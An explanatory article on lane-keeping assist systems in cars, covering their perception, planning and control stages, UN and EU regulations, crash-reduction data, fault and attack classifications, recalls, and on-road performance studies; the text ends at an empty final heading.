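# The safety of lane-keeping assist systems: failures, attacks and formal verification

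## What lane-keeping assistance does and how it works

Lane-keeping assistance is a group of driver-assistance functions that use a camera to find the lane markings ahead of a car and help the driver stay between them. The functions that steer are called lane-keeping assist (LKA), and they range from a brief nudge at the edge of the lane to continuous steering along its centre. The driver remains responsible for the car in either case. Warning systems reached European trucks in 2000, and Honda put a steering system on its Inspire saloon in Japan in 2003. Most new cars in the United States now have some form of LKA, and the European Union requires one form of it on new cars and vans. An error in an LKA system can steer a car out of its lane. Safety engineers and security researchers have studied this risk, and more recently computer scientists have tried to prove mathematically that it cannot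 happen.

### Who steers and who watches the road

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US road-safety regulator NHTSA pool data, gives working definitions of three lane-support features in *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024). Lane departure warning alerts the driver as the car approaches or crosses a marking, but does not steer. Corrective lane-keeping assist adds momentary steering support at that point. (A few older designs pulled the car back by braking individual wheels.) Lane centring gives sustained steering support to keep the car at or near the middle of the lane.

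SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. Warning and correction are level 0 because neither takes over any part of the driving for more than a moment. Lane centring is level 1, and becomes part of a level 2 system when adaptive cruise control manages the speed at the same time. At levels 0 to 2, the driver must watch the road at all times.

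Automated lane keeping has a similar name but divides the work very differently between driver and system. On suitable motorways, a level 3 system of this kind steers, brakes and monitors the traffic by itself. The driver may attend to something else but must take back the wheel when the system signals, normally within ten seconds. UN Regulation 157, which covers these systems, entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020).

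| System | Who steers | Who must watch the road | SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | Driver | Driver | 0 |
| Corrective lane-keeping assist | Driver, with a brief correction near the marking | Driver | 0 |
| Lane centring | System, continuously, with the driver able to steer over it | Driver | 1, or 2 with adaptive cruise control |
| Automated lane keeping (Regulation 157) | System | System, until it hands back control | 3 |

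Brand names do not follow these lines. "Lane keeping assist" in one brochure means correction, and in another it means centring.

### From camera image to steering torque

*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of an LKA system into perception, planning and control. The system uses all three when, for example, a car on a straight motorway begins to drift to the left.

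A camera behind the windscreen photographs the road many times a second, and software looks for lane lines in each image. Older software picked out sharp changes in brightness and fitted lines through them. Newer software uses neural networks trained on pictures of roads. Both estimate where the left and right lines run relative to the car and grade how clearly they detected them. In the vehicle data that Wang and colleagues analysed, the grades are 0 for no line, 1 for a clear line, 2 for a blurred line and 3 for a clear line of a special type, such as a dashed or yellow one.

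The software works out the car's position in the lane from its distances to the two lane markings. If distances to the left are positive and distances to the right are negative, the lane centre is at their average. With the left marking 1.5 m away and the right marking 2.1 m away, the average is (1.5 − 2.1)/2 = −0.3, so the centre is 0.3 m to the car's right. The software also estimates the heading error, which is the angle between the car's direction and the lane's direction.

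Planning turns this state into a path. A corrective system first determines whether to act, and normally does nothing if the driver has signalled a lane change or the car is well clear of the marking. A lane-centring system always has a target path, which follows the middle of the lane.

The control stage then converts the path into a steering request, which is either a wheel angle or a torque (a turning force). The request goes to the electric power steering unit over the CAN bus, the network that the car's control units share to exchange data. The steering unit then drives the same motor that helps the driver turn the wheel when parking. Designers limit the torque and how fast the steering angle can change, so that a wrong request cannot jerk the wheel. These limits also restrict how sharply the system can follow a bend.

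A sensor in the steering column measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel, so the driver can override the system by turning firmly enough. Many cars also use this measurement to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel. Meanwhile, the camera takes more images, and the cycle repeats with the car's new position.

The rest of the system depends on the camera detecting the lane lines correctly. If the controller receives an offset of 0.3 m when the true offset is zero, it will smoothly steer the car 0.3 m away from the centre of the lane, even with no fault in any component.

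### A simple model of the motion

Two equations describe most of what matters for timing. Let y be the car's sideways distance from the lane centre, θ its heading error in radians, v its speed, and κ the curvature of its path, which is one divided by the radius of the turn. On a straight road:

dy/dt = v sin θ ≈ vθ

dθ/dt = vκ

In the first equation, the offset's rate of change is the speed times the heading error. In the second, the heading's rate of change is the speed times the path curvature. Steering therefore affects the offset indirectly. Turning the wheels changes the curvature, which gradually changes the heading, which in turn gradually changes the position. On a bend the lane also turns, so its curvature is subtracted from the car's, and the second equation becomes dθ/dt = v(κ − κ_lane).

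At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car with a heading error of one degree (0.0175 radians) drifts sideways at 30 × 0.0175 ≈ 0.52 m/s. If the car is 1.9 m wide and starts in the centre of a lane 3.6 m wide, it has (3.6 − 1.9)/2 = 0.85 m to spare on each side, so its wheels reach the marking after 0.85/0.52 ≈ 1.6 seconds, or about 49 m of travel.

If the same car enters a gentle curve of 1,000 m radius, perfectly centred, and its wheels stay straight, its heading error grows by 0.03 radians each second. Its offset grows as ½v²κ_lane t², or 0.45t² metres, so it reaches the marking in 1.4 seconds. A driver whose lane-centring system stops steering in such a curve has roughly that long to notice and respond.

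The model ignores tyre slip, crosswind, the slope of the road surface and the lag of the steering motor. For small angles and steady speeds, it gives times of the right order of magnitude, but an engineer designing a controller would want a more complete model.

### What the regulations require

Countries that apply the UN agreement on vehicle rules, among them the EU members, Japan and the United Kingdom, approve steering equipment under *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018). The regulation distinguishes a "corrective steering function", which changes the steering angle for a limited time, for example to correct a lane departure, from "automatically commanded" steering. In automatically commanded steering, category B1 helps the driver keep the car in the chosen lane, while category B2 keeps it there for extended periods without further command or confirmation from the driver. The driver can override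 any of these functions at any time by deliberate action, for instance to avoid an unforeseen object in the road.

For category B1 systems, Regulation 79 also requires that the driver be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of effort at the wheel, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. In passenger cars, the manufacturer may not specify the system for sideways accelerations above 3 m/s². Sideways acceleration in the model is v²κ, so at 30 m/s this limit corresponds to a curve of 300 m radius.

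The 2018 text excluded category B2 until specific provisions existed. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, has since filled that gap. It covers "driver control assistance systems", which support both steering and speed on a sustained basis. It keeps the 3 m/s² limit on sideways acceleration for cars and light vans, sets a limit of 2.5 m/s² for buses and heavier goods vehicles, and limits sideways jerk (the rate at which the acceleration changes) to 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second. It states that bad weather, different tyres or a sloping road may prevent the system from reaching the acceleration specified by the manufacturer. The driver remains responsible and must be able to override or deactivate the system safely at any time. The system must check that the driver is engaged, warn a driver who is not, and stop the vehicle if the driver does not respond to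 the warnings.

These limits determine how late a correction can begin. If the car is drifting at one degree and 30 m/s, and its sideways acceleration rises and falls at 5 m/s³, straightening it takes about 0.65 seconds, with a peak acceleration of 1.6 m/s². The car drifts another 0.17 m in that time, so the system has about 1.3 of the 1.6 seconds before the car would reach the marking to detect the drift and decide to act. A corrective system that waits until the wheel touches the line is too late to keep the car inside it.

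The newer Regulation 171 applies to a steering function approved under Regulation 79 only if the manufacturer declares that function part of a driver control assistance system. This holds even when cruise control is running at the same time. According to the rulemaking tracker GlobalAutoRegs, amendments to Regulation 79 that took effect on 26 September 2025 aligned its text with Regulation 171. The proposal's purpose, according to the same source, was to require vehicles with B2 functions to comply with the 01 series of amendments to Regulation 171, or a later series. The 01 series added the requirements for hands-free driving and for manoeuvres that the system starts itself. Ordinary B1 lane centring, with the driver's hands on the wheel, can still be approved under Regulation 79.

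EU Regulation 2019/2144 requires new cars and vans to have an emergency lane-keeping system, which combines a warning with a correction. The requirement has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars and vans since July 2024. The driver must be able to override the system and may switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the vehicle starts. The regulation does not require lane centring. The UN has since adopted the EU's technical rules as Regulation 178. The United Nations (2025) circulated a draft for cars and light vans, and the regulation entered into force on 11 January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A separate UN regulation covers cybersecurity.

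### Adoption and crashes prevented

Manufacturers in the United States adopted the function voluntarily. Among the vehicles that PARTS counted, corrective LKA rose from 1.4 percent of model year 2015 to 86.3 percent of model year 2023. Over the same years, warning rose from 12.6 to 92.5 percent and lane centring from 0.8 to 53.9 percent. The counts cover factory-installed systems from nine manufacturers with about 80 percent of the US market, and the last model year includes only vehicles built by the end of July 2023. Manufacturers decided which of their vehicles met the definitions, and PARTS did not test the systems' performance.

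The best recent evidence on crashes is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). It links build records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states, identifying 7.7 million vehicles in crashes between 2016 and 2023. Police reports do not show how far each car had driven, so the analysts measured exposure by counting crashes in which another vehicle struck the car from behind, which lane keeping should not affect. They compared these with single-vehicle road departures, which it might prevent. If cars without lane keeping had 100 road departures for every 1,000 rear impacts, and cars with it had 95, the estimated reduction would be 5 percent. The analysts then used a regression to adjust for driver age, alcohol, weather, speed limit and other factors.

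The table gives the estimated reduction in single-vehicle road departures, against vehicles with none of the three functions. Brackets hold 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Functions on the vehicle | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
| Warning and correction | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
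| Warning, correction and centring | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

PARTS found no statistically significant effect from warning alone. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on warning systems that found reductions of 11 to 21 percent, but the results are not strictly comparable because PARTS left out sideswipes and other two-vehicle crashes where it could not tell which car had left its lane. Vehicles that could also steer did better than vehicles with neither feature, and the difference was modest but statistically significant.

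The data support a benefit from steering assistance but do not show how much, if anything, centring adds to it. No car in the comparison had centring on its own. PARTS describes the full package as having the greatest and most consistent benefit, and only that package had a significant effect on fatal and serious crashes. However, the interval for that effect nearly reaches zero, and the package's estimated benefit for all crashes is slightly lower than that of correction without centring. The intervals for the different packages also overlap heavily.

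All these figures are small compared with the 49 percent reduction in front-to-rear crashes that PARTS found for automatic emergency braking. Part of the gap may exist because drivers switch lane keeping off. PARTS knew which functions each car was built with but not which were on at the time of the crash, and earlier research had found that drivers use lane keeping less than other assistance features. If half the drivers had switched it off, a 5 percent reduction across all the cars would mean about 10 percent among those with it on. Using rear impacts as the comparison crashes is another weakness, because cars tend to run off fast rural roads while rear impacts happen more often elsewhere. The number of rear impacts may therefore be a poor measure of how exposed cars were to the risk of running off the road.

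PARTS found no significant change between model years 2015–2019 and 2020–2023, so the data do not firmly show that newer lane-keeping systems prevent more crashes than older ones. The analysts also could not account for the conditions each system was built for. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silence Is Not Assurance* that the benefit is uneven because the camera can perform worse where markings are worn, contrast is low or weather hides the lane.

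## Four causes of an unwanted drift: fault, performance limit, misuse and attack

A car with lane keeping switched on may drift out of its lane because a part is broken, the camera performs poorly on that road, the driver is using the system wrongly, or somebody has tampered with it. Engineers can rarely tell which from the car's motion alone. They still treat the causes separately, because a more reliable chip does not make faded lane markings easier to detect, and forged messages on the CAN bus would still get through with a better camera. Three international standards divide these causes among them.

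A fault is an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can make a component fail. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Its goal is functional safety, which the companion standard ISO 21448 describes as "the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour" (ISO, 2022). Faults can be random, such as a solder joint that cracks in one car, or systematic, such as a programming error in every car with the same software.

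ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it, while ISO 21448 covers functions that can be dangerous even when they work as intended. ISO 21448 calls such a performance limit a functional insufficiency. Either the specification has a gap (for example, nobody decided what the car should do where two sets of lane lines overlap) or the technology falls short (for example, the camera's range is too short). The insufficiency can cause harm only when a circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, activates it.

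Misuse means using the system in a way its maker did not intend. It includes mistakes and overconfidence but excludes deliberate alterations and any intention to cause harm. ISO distinguishes direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse, such as switching on a motorway function in a town, helps cause the car's wrong behaviour. Indirect misuse, such as falling asleep while the car steers, makes that behaviour harder to control or a crash more severe.

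In an attack, someone deliberately exploits a security vulnerability in the vehicle. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering, covers attacks, which ISO 21448 explicitly excludes.

| Cause | Standard | Lane-keeping example | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | ISO 26262 | A sensor reports the driver's steering in the wrong direction | Better testing, self-checks, spare components |
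| Performance limit | ISO 21448 | Low sun hides the lane lines from the camera | A better function, or limits on where it works |
| Foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448, with ISO 26262 | A driver looks away for a long time | Driver monitoring, clearer displays |
| Attack | ISO/SAE 21434 | A forged steering request on the CAN bus | Security controls |

### Four hard cases

If a road crew paints temporary lines through roadworks but leaves an old line in place, and the car follows the old one, the cause is a performance limit, because no component has failed and nobody meant any harm. If the manual tells drivers not to use the system in roadworks, the same drift also involves misuse. ISO counts switching a system on outside the conditions in its manual as direct misuse, even if the car cannot prevent it. Both labels apply because direct misuse can itself be a triggering condition, and here the driver's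 choice exposes the weakness that causes the drift. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, so the manufacturer must still consider the hazard even if the manual warns against such use.

A camera that sits slightly crooked after a windscreen change is harder to classify. If it is turned one degree to the side, it misplaces a line 20 m ahead by about 0.35 m, enough to pull the car visibly off centre. If the workshop skipped the required calibration, the camera is outside its specified position and the cause looks like a fault. If the camera is within its permitted tolerance and the software still cannot handle the error, the cause is a performance limit. The new glass might also bend light differently from the old, and ISO assigns the optical properties of the windscreen to ISO 21448. The missing alarm is also a fault if a self-check should have caught the error and did not, but it is a gap in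 the specification if nobody thought to require that check.

A driver who rests a hand on the wheel and looks away commits indirect misuse. This cannot make the car drift, but it removes the person who would have corrected the drift, so a crash also needs some other cause. In ISO's example of a level 2 car with a driver-monitoring camera, harm requires that one weakness sends the car along the wrong path, the driver is inattentive, and a separate weakness stops the camera from detecting the inattention in time. Fitting a device to defeat the monitoring is not misuse in ISO's sense, because the definition excludes deliberate alterations.

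When a lane-centring system follows a stripe that a vandal sprayed across the road with no thought of cars, the stripe is a triggering condition, like a tar seam or a shadow. The same stripe is an attack if somebody painted it to mislead cars, although the camera receives the same image and the same improvement in perception would help against both. The difference matters when engineers estimate risk, because they can accept a performance limit if its trigger is rare enough. Vandals seldom happen to paint a convincing lane line in a dangerous place, but an attacker can choose the place and the pattern, so rarity is much less reassuring.

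ISO acknowledges that one could read functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. The two can be distinguished by the specification, since a system has a fault when it departs from its specification and a performance limit when it follows a bad one. If the specification is vague, or only the manufacturer has seen it, an outsider may be unable to tell which of the two occurred.

### Faults in steering, sensors and software

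*Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, a study by Becker, Brewer and colleagues for the US Department of Transportation, identified four vehicle-level hazards of a generic electric power steering system. The car may move sideways too much, too fast or in the wrong direction. It may move sideways too little or too slowly. Power assistance may fail suddenly and without warning. In cars that also steer their rear wheels, a badly positioned rear axle may cause drag and make the car less responsive.

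The simple motion model from the opening section shows how much time each kind of steering fault leaves the driver to react. The table uses that section's example of a centred car travelling at 30 m/s and a bend of 1,000 m radius, and assumes the driver does nothing.

| Steering fault | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | The car enters the bend and its wheels stay straight | Reaches the outer marking in 1.4 s |
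| Excessive | The car turns twice as sharply as the bend | Reaches the inner marking in 1.4 s |
| Reversed | The car turns away from the bend as sharply as it should turn into it | Reaches the outer marking in 1.0 s |
| Stuck | The car leaves the bend with its steering frozen at the bend's angle | Reaches the marking in 1.4 s |
| Late | Steering starts half a second after the bend does | 0.11 m off centre and moving outwards at 0.45 m/s |

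Limits on torque and steering rate give the driver more time to respond to excessive or reversed steering. ISO suggests deciding how much authority a lane-keeping system should have by comparing the push from an unwanted intervention with that of a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle. Torque and rate limits do not help when steering is lost or sticks at an angle that was correct a moment earlier.

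Sensor faults can cause several of the problems listed in this table. Becker and colleagues describe a sensor that reads the driver's torque in the wrong direction, so the motor pushes against the driver. One faulty reading can also disrupt the hands-on check and the driver's override, because both often rely on the same sensor.

Software faults may appear only in particular surroundings. Ford described one such fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V165* (2026), a type of defect report that US manufacturers must file with the road-safety regulator. A camera-processing module can overload and reset while tracking many moving vehicles and pedestrians, and the driver may then see the message "Lane-Keeping System Off". Repeated resets can disable the functions persistently. Most of the affected cars in the warranty data were chauffeured vehicles in dense cities. Ford decided in April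 2025 that the problem posed no unreasonable risk, then reopened the case in March 2026 after discussions with NHTSA. Ford knew of no accidents or injuries. Its report covers 339,619 Ford and Lincoln vehicles, whereas NHTSA (2026) gave 254,640 in a letter about the same recall.

The Ford case could also be classed as either a fault or a performance limit. A module that resets itself is malfunctioning, which suggests a fault. But ISO lists limited computing performance as an example of a performance insufficiency, and that also describes a module that runs out of capacity in heavy traffic.

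Losing a function is more dangerous when the driver does not know about it. Volkswagen recalled 1,620 Audi cars from model year 2019 because a software error could turn off their lane departure warning. According to the recall notice *Lane departure warning deactivated* (2026), drivers might keep relying on a system that no longer worked. The cars had already been repaired under an earlier recall.

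### Two recalls that involved lane keeping

Honda recalled 17,330 Acura RDX cars from model year 2025 because of a systematic fault, and active lane keeping was only one of the conditions that triggered it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V582* (2025), Honda traced the problem to a supplier that, while revising the power-steering software, had entered a wrong value for how the steering returns towards the centre. If the driver steers sharply during a turn, with the car in Comfort mode and lane keeping active, a calculated output can cross a safety threshold. The software then registers a fault that does not exist and switches off power assistance mid-turn. The driver can still steer, but with more effort. Honda had received 84 warranty claims and no reports of injury by 28 August 2025.

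VinFast, a Vietnamese carmaker, recalled all 6,314 of its VF 8 cars in the United States because of problems with their lane-keeping system. NHTSA had opened an investigation in September 2024 after 14 owners complained that the system had trouble detecting lanes, steered wrongly and was hard to override (NHTSA, *PE24025 Open Resume*). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V559* (2025), VinFast acknowledged that in wide, sweeping turns the car could apply steering that drivers found difficult to override. Testing had also shown the system keeping close to the inside line. The company attributed the problem to the tuning of torque ratios and promised software that would make the system easier to override, reduce vibration in the wheel and return control to the driver more slowly.

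VinFast described the danger as a level and feel of intervention that unfamiliar drivers might not expect. CarComplaints' *VinFast VF 8 Lane Keep Assist Recall Closes Federal Investigation* quotes a stronger finding by NHTSA's engineers, that the system could make the car "deviate laterally outside of the intended travel lane" in sweeping curves. One complaint linked lane keeping to a crash that killed four people, but NHTSA found no evidence for the link, and the crash conditions did not match those in its tests. VinFast reported no crashes or injuries in the United States from the defect.

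VinFast's recall report identifies no broken component and estimates that every recalled car has the defect. This suggests a performance limit, if the engineers tuned the steering as they intended. If their specification called for an override that the tuning failed to deliver, the cause was a fault. The report does not establish which it was, and US recall law does not require it to, because a safety defect is grounds for a recall in either case.

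Some steering recalls are unrelated to lane keeping. Honda recalled 1,693,199 vehicles because of damage to the steering gearbox, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V744* (2026) tracks the recall's progress. Motor1's *Honda Recalls 1.7 Million Cars Over Increased 'Steering Difficulty'* describes excessive friction between parts that may have been made incorrectly. This mechanical defect lies outside ISO 26262, and a driver would feel it even with every assistance function turned off.

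### Switching off or steering on

Designers can make a car respond to a detected fault in one of two ways. A fail-safe system moves to a safe state, which ISO 26262 defines as an operating mode without unreasonable risk. For power steering, Becker and colleagues give the examples of turning off assistance only at high speeds or turning it off entirely, with a warning to the driver in either case. The driver can then steer by muscle power, because the steering column still connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. A fail-safe design needs only two controllers that check each other. If their outputs disagree, the system shuts down without having to determine which is wrong.

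A fail-operational system keeps its essential functions after any first fault. It can use three controllers that vote, so that two can outvote a faulty third. It can also use two controllers, each of which stops sending commands if it detects an internal failure, so that the other takes over. Sensors, power supplies and motors also need backups, which adds cost. After one fault, the remaining parts may only be enough to make the system fail-safe, so the driver still needs a warning to have the car repaired.

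Whether switching off is safe depends on who was steering. With corrective lane keeping, the driver was already steering and loses only a backup. With lane centring, switching off in a bend creates the "lost" case in the table above. An attentive driver with hands on the wheel can usually continue the turn, although this is harder if power assistance is also lost. A driver who is looking at a phone must notice the warning, look up, understand the situation and steer within 1.4 seconds.

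For this reason Becker and colleagues divide level 2 driving into cases where the system can keep the driver engaged and cases where it cannot. They argue that an immediate return to manual steering may not be safe in the second case. They propose either fully fail-operational steering or ordinary steering with a second means of turning the car, such as braking the wheels on one side harder than on the other. At level 3 some such backup is necessary, because the car must still be steered while the driver prepares to take over. If the driver has ten seconds to do so, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 300 m in that time.

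A fail-safe lane-centring system relies on checking that the driver is ready, and that check can also be faulty. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V377* (2026) describes Ford's recall of 1,013 Lincoln Nautilus cars in which friction and inertia in the steering can produce torque that the software registers as the driver's hands on the wheel. The system may then fail to warn the driver to hold the wheel. Ford had issued a remedy in 2019, but its records showed the repair as complete on cars that may never have received the right software. The fault lets misuse go undetected, so the driver may be unprepared when lane centring later shuts down for an unrelated reason. Ford knew of no accidents or injuries caused by the fault.

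Shutting down can also be the wrong response to a minor error. Honda's recall of 635,808 Honda and Acura vehicles in October 2026 concerned power-steering software that, according to the trade newsletter Dealership Guy, divides by zero under certain driving conditions and was set to disable assistance when that happens. Daily Voice's *Dangerous Steering Problem Prompts Massive Recall Of 635K Hondas, Acuras* (2026) reports 146 warranty claims and one injury, and neither account connects the fault to lane keeping. In this recall and that of the Acura RDX, the protective response took assistance away from drivers whose steering hardware had not failed. Setting a monitor's threshold too tightly makes such shutdowns more likely, while a looser threshold lets wrong steering continue for longer before the system reacts.

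## How production systems fail on the road and what they tell the driver

Recall reports describe defects but contain little about performance limits, and carmakers seldom publish records of those limits. Outside researchers have therefore begun to record production cars on ordinary roads and compare how the cars behaved with what their dashboards showed.

### The OpenLKA recordings

Much of this work uses one open dataset, *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025), which covers 389.1 hours of driving in 62 car models. Three drivers recorded 323 of those hours in and around Tampa, Florida. They rented 19 models and left lane keeping on whenever they safely could. Another 49 drivers contributed the rest from more than 80 cities worldwide, adding snow, dust storms and mountain roads.

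Each car carried a device behind the windscreen that filmed the road and copied messages from the CAN bus. The device can run openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, but in the Florida tests it only recorded, and the car's own system did the steering. The messages showed when lane keeping was on, when it switched off and, in many models, whether the car's camera had detected the lines. Openpilot's vision software estimated the distance to each line from the device's video, so the researchers could measure the car's position without relying on the manufacturer.

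That measure is an estimate. The researchers checked that the lane width it implied stayed nearly constant, and that changes in the estimated position matched the car's measured sideways speed. These checks show that the estimates are consistent, but they don't measure the error against a surveyed position. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, labelled the weather, light and state of the markings. Its labels agreed with human labels more than 94 percent of the time in a sample of 2,000 images, and when they disagreed, it often rated the conditions as worse than the humans did.

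### Failures of perception, planning and control

The performance study by Wang and colleagues, cited in the opening section, uses these recordings. They extracted the driving in which a car was more than 0.25 m from the lane centre or its lane keeping disengaged. They classed any disengagement, or any offset above 0.65 m, as a critical failure. The opening section's example car has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so an offset of 0.65 m leaves its wheels 20 cm from the marking. Under this definition, a system fails critically if it drifts towards a truck, but also if it detects that it has reached its limits and hands back control in time.

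On flat, gently curving roads with clear markings and good visibility, the cars stayed within 0.2 m of the lane centre. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures in other conditions by the stage where they seemed to begin.

Perception failed most clearly where the lines contrasted poorly with the road. On a pale surface with white markings, one car drifted 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left while a large truck was passing on the left, and the driver had to take over. Worn paint, spray from other vehicles, snow and low sun also made the lines harder to detect. Where a line disappeared at a ramp or merge, some cars continued correctly, but others lost the lane or followed the wrong line.

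Planning can fail even when the camera has detected the lines. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 0.4 m to the left as its lane merged with another, and then its lane keeping disengaged. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed centred where a lane split off, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it followed the left line, which did not change. This suggests that the two systems are designed differently, but it doesn't prove it, because the cars were on different stretches of road.

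Control failed in a sharp left-hand bend, where an Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 m to the right of the lane centre. In a 3.6 m lane, that would put the wheels of a 1.9 m wide car about 35 cm over the marking. Wang and colleagues think a limit on torque or steering rate may have been responsible. They had no access to the manufacturers' software, so they diagnosed all three categories of failure from recorded signals.

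Faded markings, low contrast and sharp curves were the most common single factors in the failures. The *OpenLKA* paper attributes more than 60 percent of disengagements to conditions that made the lane harder to see. These shares depend partly on how often the drivers met each condition, so they do not measure how dangerous each one is. Florida has a lot of heavy rain and almost no snow, so a similar study in Norway might rank the causes differently.

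Failures are also hard to reproduce. *Research on Reliability of Vehicle Line Detection and Lane Keeping Systems* (2025), from Vilnius Gediminas Technical University, reports repeated tests of three cars on a slight curve with damaged markings, on a wet road with snow at the edges. Lane keeping failed in one or two runs out of four under the same conditions. It also failed occasionally when the road was dry. On a straight road with good markings, all three cars responded in time as they approached the line. A driver whose system has handled a difficult spot safely therefore has little assurance that it will do so again.

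The same researchers simulated a generic lane-keeping system at 60 km/h. On a bend, it recovered after a 19.5 m gap in the lane markings but left the lane after a 20.7 m gap. The car crosses either gap in about 1.2 seconds. The result shows that a slightly longer gap can make the system fail, but the exact length applies only to that model and bend.

### Why a car runs wide in a bend

A car following a bend of curvature κ at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²κ. If the road is banked, gravity supplies part of it. Wang and colleagues assume that the steering torque T is proportional to the rest:

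T = K(v²κ − gφ)

Here K is a constant for the car, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle in radians. A limit on the system's torque also limits how sharp a bend it can follow at a given speed. In a sharper bend, the car turns less than the road and drifts towards the outer marking, even if the camera has detected both lines and the planned path is correct.

A limit on how fast the torque may change causes a separate problem at the start of the bend. Road builders usually increase the curvature gradually over a transition, so κ rises with the distance x along the road. At a steady speed, and with constant banking, the torque must rise at the rate

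dT/dt = K v² × v(dκ/dx) = K v³(dκ/dx)

The factor v² appears because a faster car needs more sideways acceleration in the same bend. The extra factor v appears because the car also passes through the transition sooner and has less time to build up that acceleration.

When a straight road tightens to a radius of 500 m over 50 m, a car travelling at 20 m/s must build up 0.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration in 2.5 seconds. At 30 m/s, it must build up 1.8 m/s² in 1.7 seconds. Driving 1.5 times as fast therefore requires 2.25 times the steering torque, and the torque must change about 3.4 times as fast.

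If the faster car can build up lateral acceleration at only two thirds of the required rate, it takes 2.5 seconds to reach the 1.8 m/s² that the bend needs. By then, according to the simple motion model, it is 0.83 m outside the lane centre and still moving outwards at 0.75 m/s, so its wheels are about to cross the marking.

Wang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the offsets they measured near the middle of bends:

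d = −8.327κ + 0.214

The offset d is in metres and κ is per metre. The negative coefficient means that cars sat further towards the outside as the bends tightened, whereas skilled human drivers tended to steer slightly towards the inside. Curvature accounted for about 67 percent of the variation in the offset (R² = 0.673). However, a bend with a radius of 167 m changes the fitted offset by only 5 cm, and a change of 1.2 m would require a radius of about 7 m. The equation therefore describes a routine bias in bends that the cars could follow. It does not predict the Ioniq 5's large excursion, which a steering limit better explains.

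The team trained two machine-learning models to predict from the road and conditions whether a car would stay centred, deviate or disengage. The risk of deviation rose markedly above a curvature of 0.006 per metre (a radius of 167 m). In a bend that sharp, a car reaches UN Regulation 79's lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s² at about 80 km/h. Reliability also tended to decline above 60.7 mph (98 km/h). Both thresholds are averages over many cars and roads, so an individual car may fail well below them or cope well above them.

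Tests on a closed track in Chengdu show how much individual cars differ. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) drove two production level 2 cars into right-hand bends, three times at each combination of speed and radius. The sideways acceleration in the table is calculated as v²κ, which ignores any banking.

| Bend radius and speed | Sideways acceleration needed | Car A | Car B |
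|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m, 60 km/h | 1.1 m/s² | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane |
| 500 m, 90 km/h | 1.3 m/s² | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane |
| 500 m, 110 km/h | 1.9 m/s² | Came within 8 cm of the line | Stayed in lane |
| 500 m, 120 km/h | 2.2 m/s² | Left the lane | Stayed in lane |
| 250 m, 90 km/h | 2.5 m/s² | Left the lane | Came within 20 cm of the line |
| 250 m, 120 km/h | 4.4 m/s² | Left the lane | Left the lane |

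In this order, each car stays in its lane up to some level of acceleration and fails above it. Car A's limit lies between 1.9 and 2.2 m/s², and car B's between 2.5 and 4.4 m/s². A limit on how fast the torque can change would produce the same pattern, and six combinations are too few to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a driver who moves from car B to car A could leave the lane on a bend that car B handled at the same speed.

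### Does the dashboard show when the lane is hard to detect?

A driver cannot see what the camera software has detected, but many cars have a lane symbol on the dashboard that changes when the system no longer detects the markings. If the symbol were reliable, it would give an attentive driver some warning of a perception failure, but not of a steering limit in a bend.

Yang and colleagues tested this symbol on the difficult drives that Wang's team had extracted from OpenLKA. Of the 41 car models in that subset, 16 broadcast a lane-detection status that the researchers could decode. Removing unsuitable recordings left 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of driving from 13 models, of which eight were Toyota or Lexus, four were Hyundai and one was Honda. The Toyota and Lexus cars transmitted the state of the display itself. The Hyundais transmitted a confidence grade and the Honda a probability,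 both of which the researchers converted into "detected" or "not detected".

Only some makes showed "not detected" more often when the markings were in poor condition. Hyundais showed it in 23 percent of seconds on faded markings and 14 percent on clear ones, and the Honda in 9 percent and 5 percent. Toyotas showed it less often on faded markings, in 21 percent of seconds against 31 percent on clear ones, although that difference was at the edge of statistical significance. The vehicle model alone predicted the status fairly well, and adding all the road and weather conditions improved the prediction only a little.

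The share of time a system spends on "not detected" depends on how often it loses the lane and how long each outage lasts. Toyotas lost the lane about as often on faded markings as on clear ones but appeared to recover it faster, which lowered their total time on "not detected". On Hyundais, the median outage lengthened from 5 seconds on clear markings to 14 seconds on faded ones. Two cars could therefore show "not detected" for the same share of a journey, one in many short outages and the other in a few long ones.

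### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

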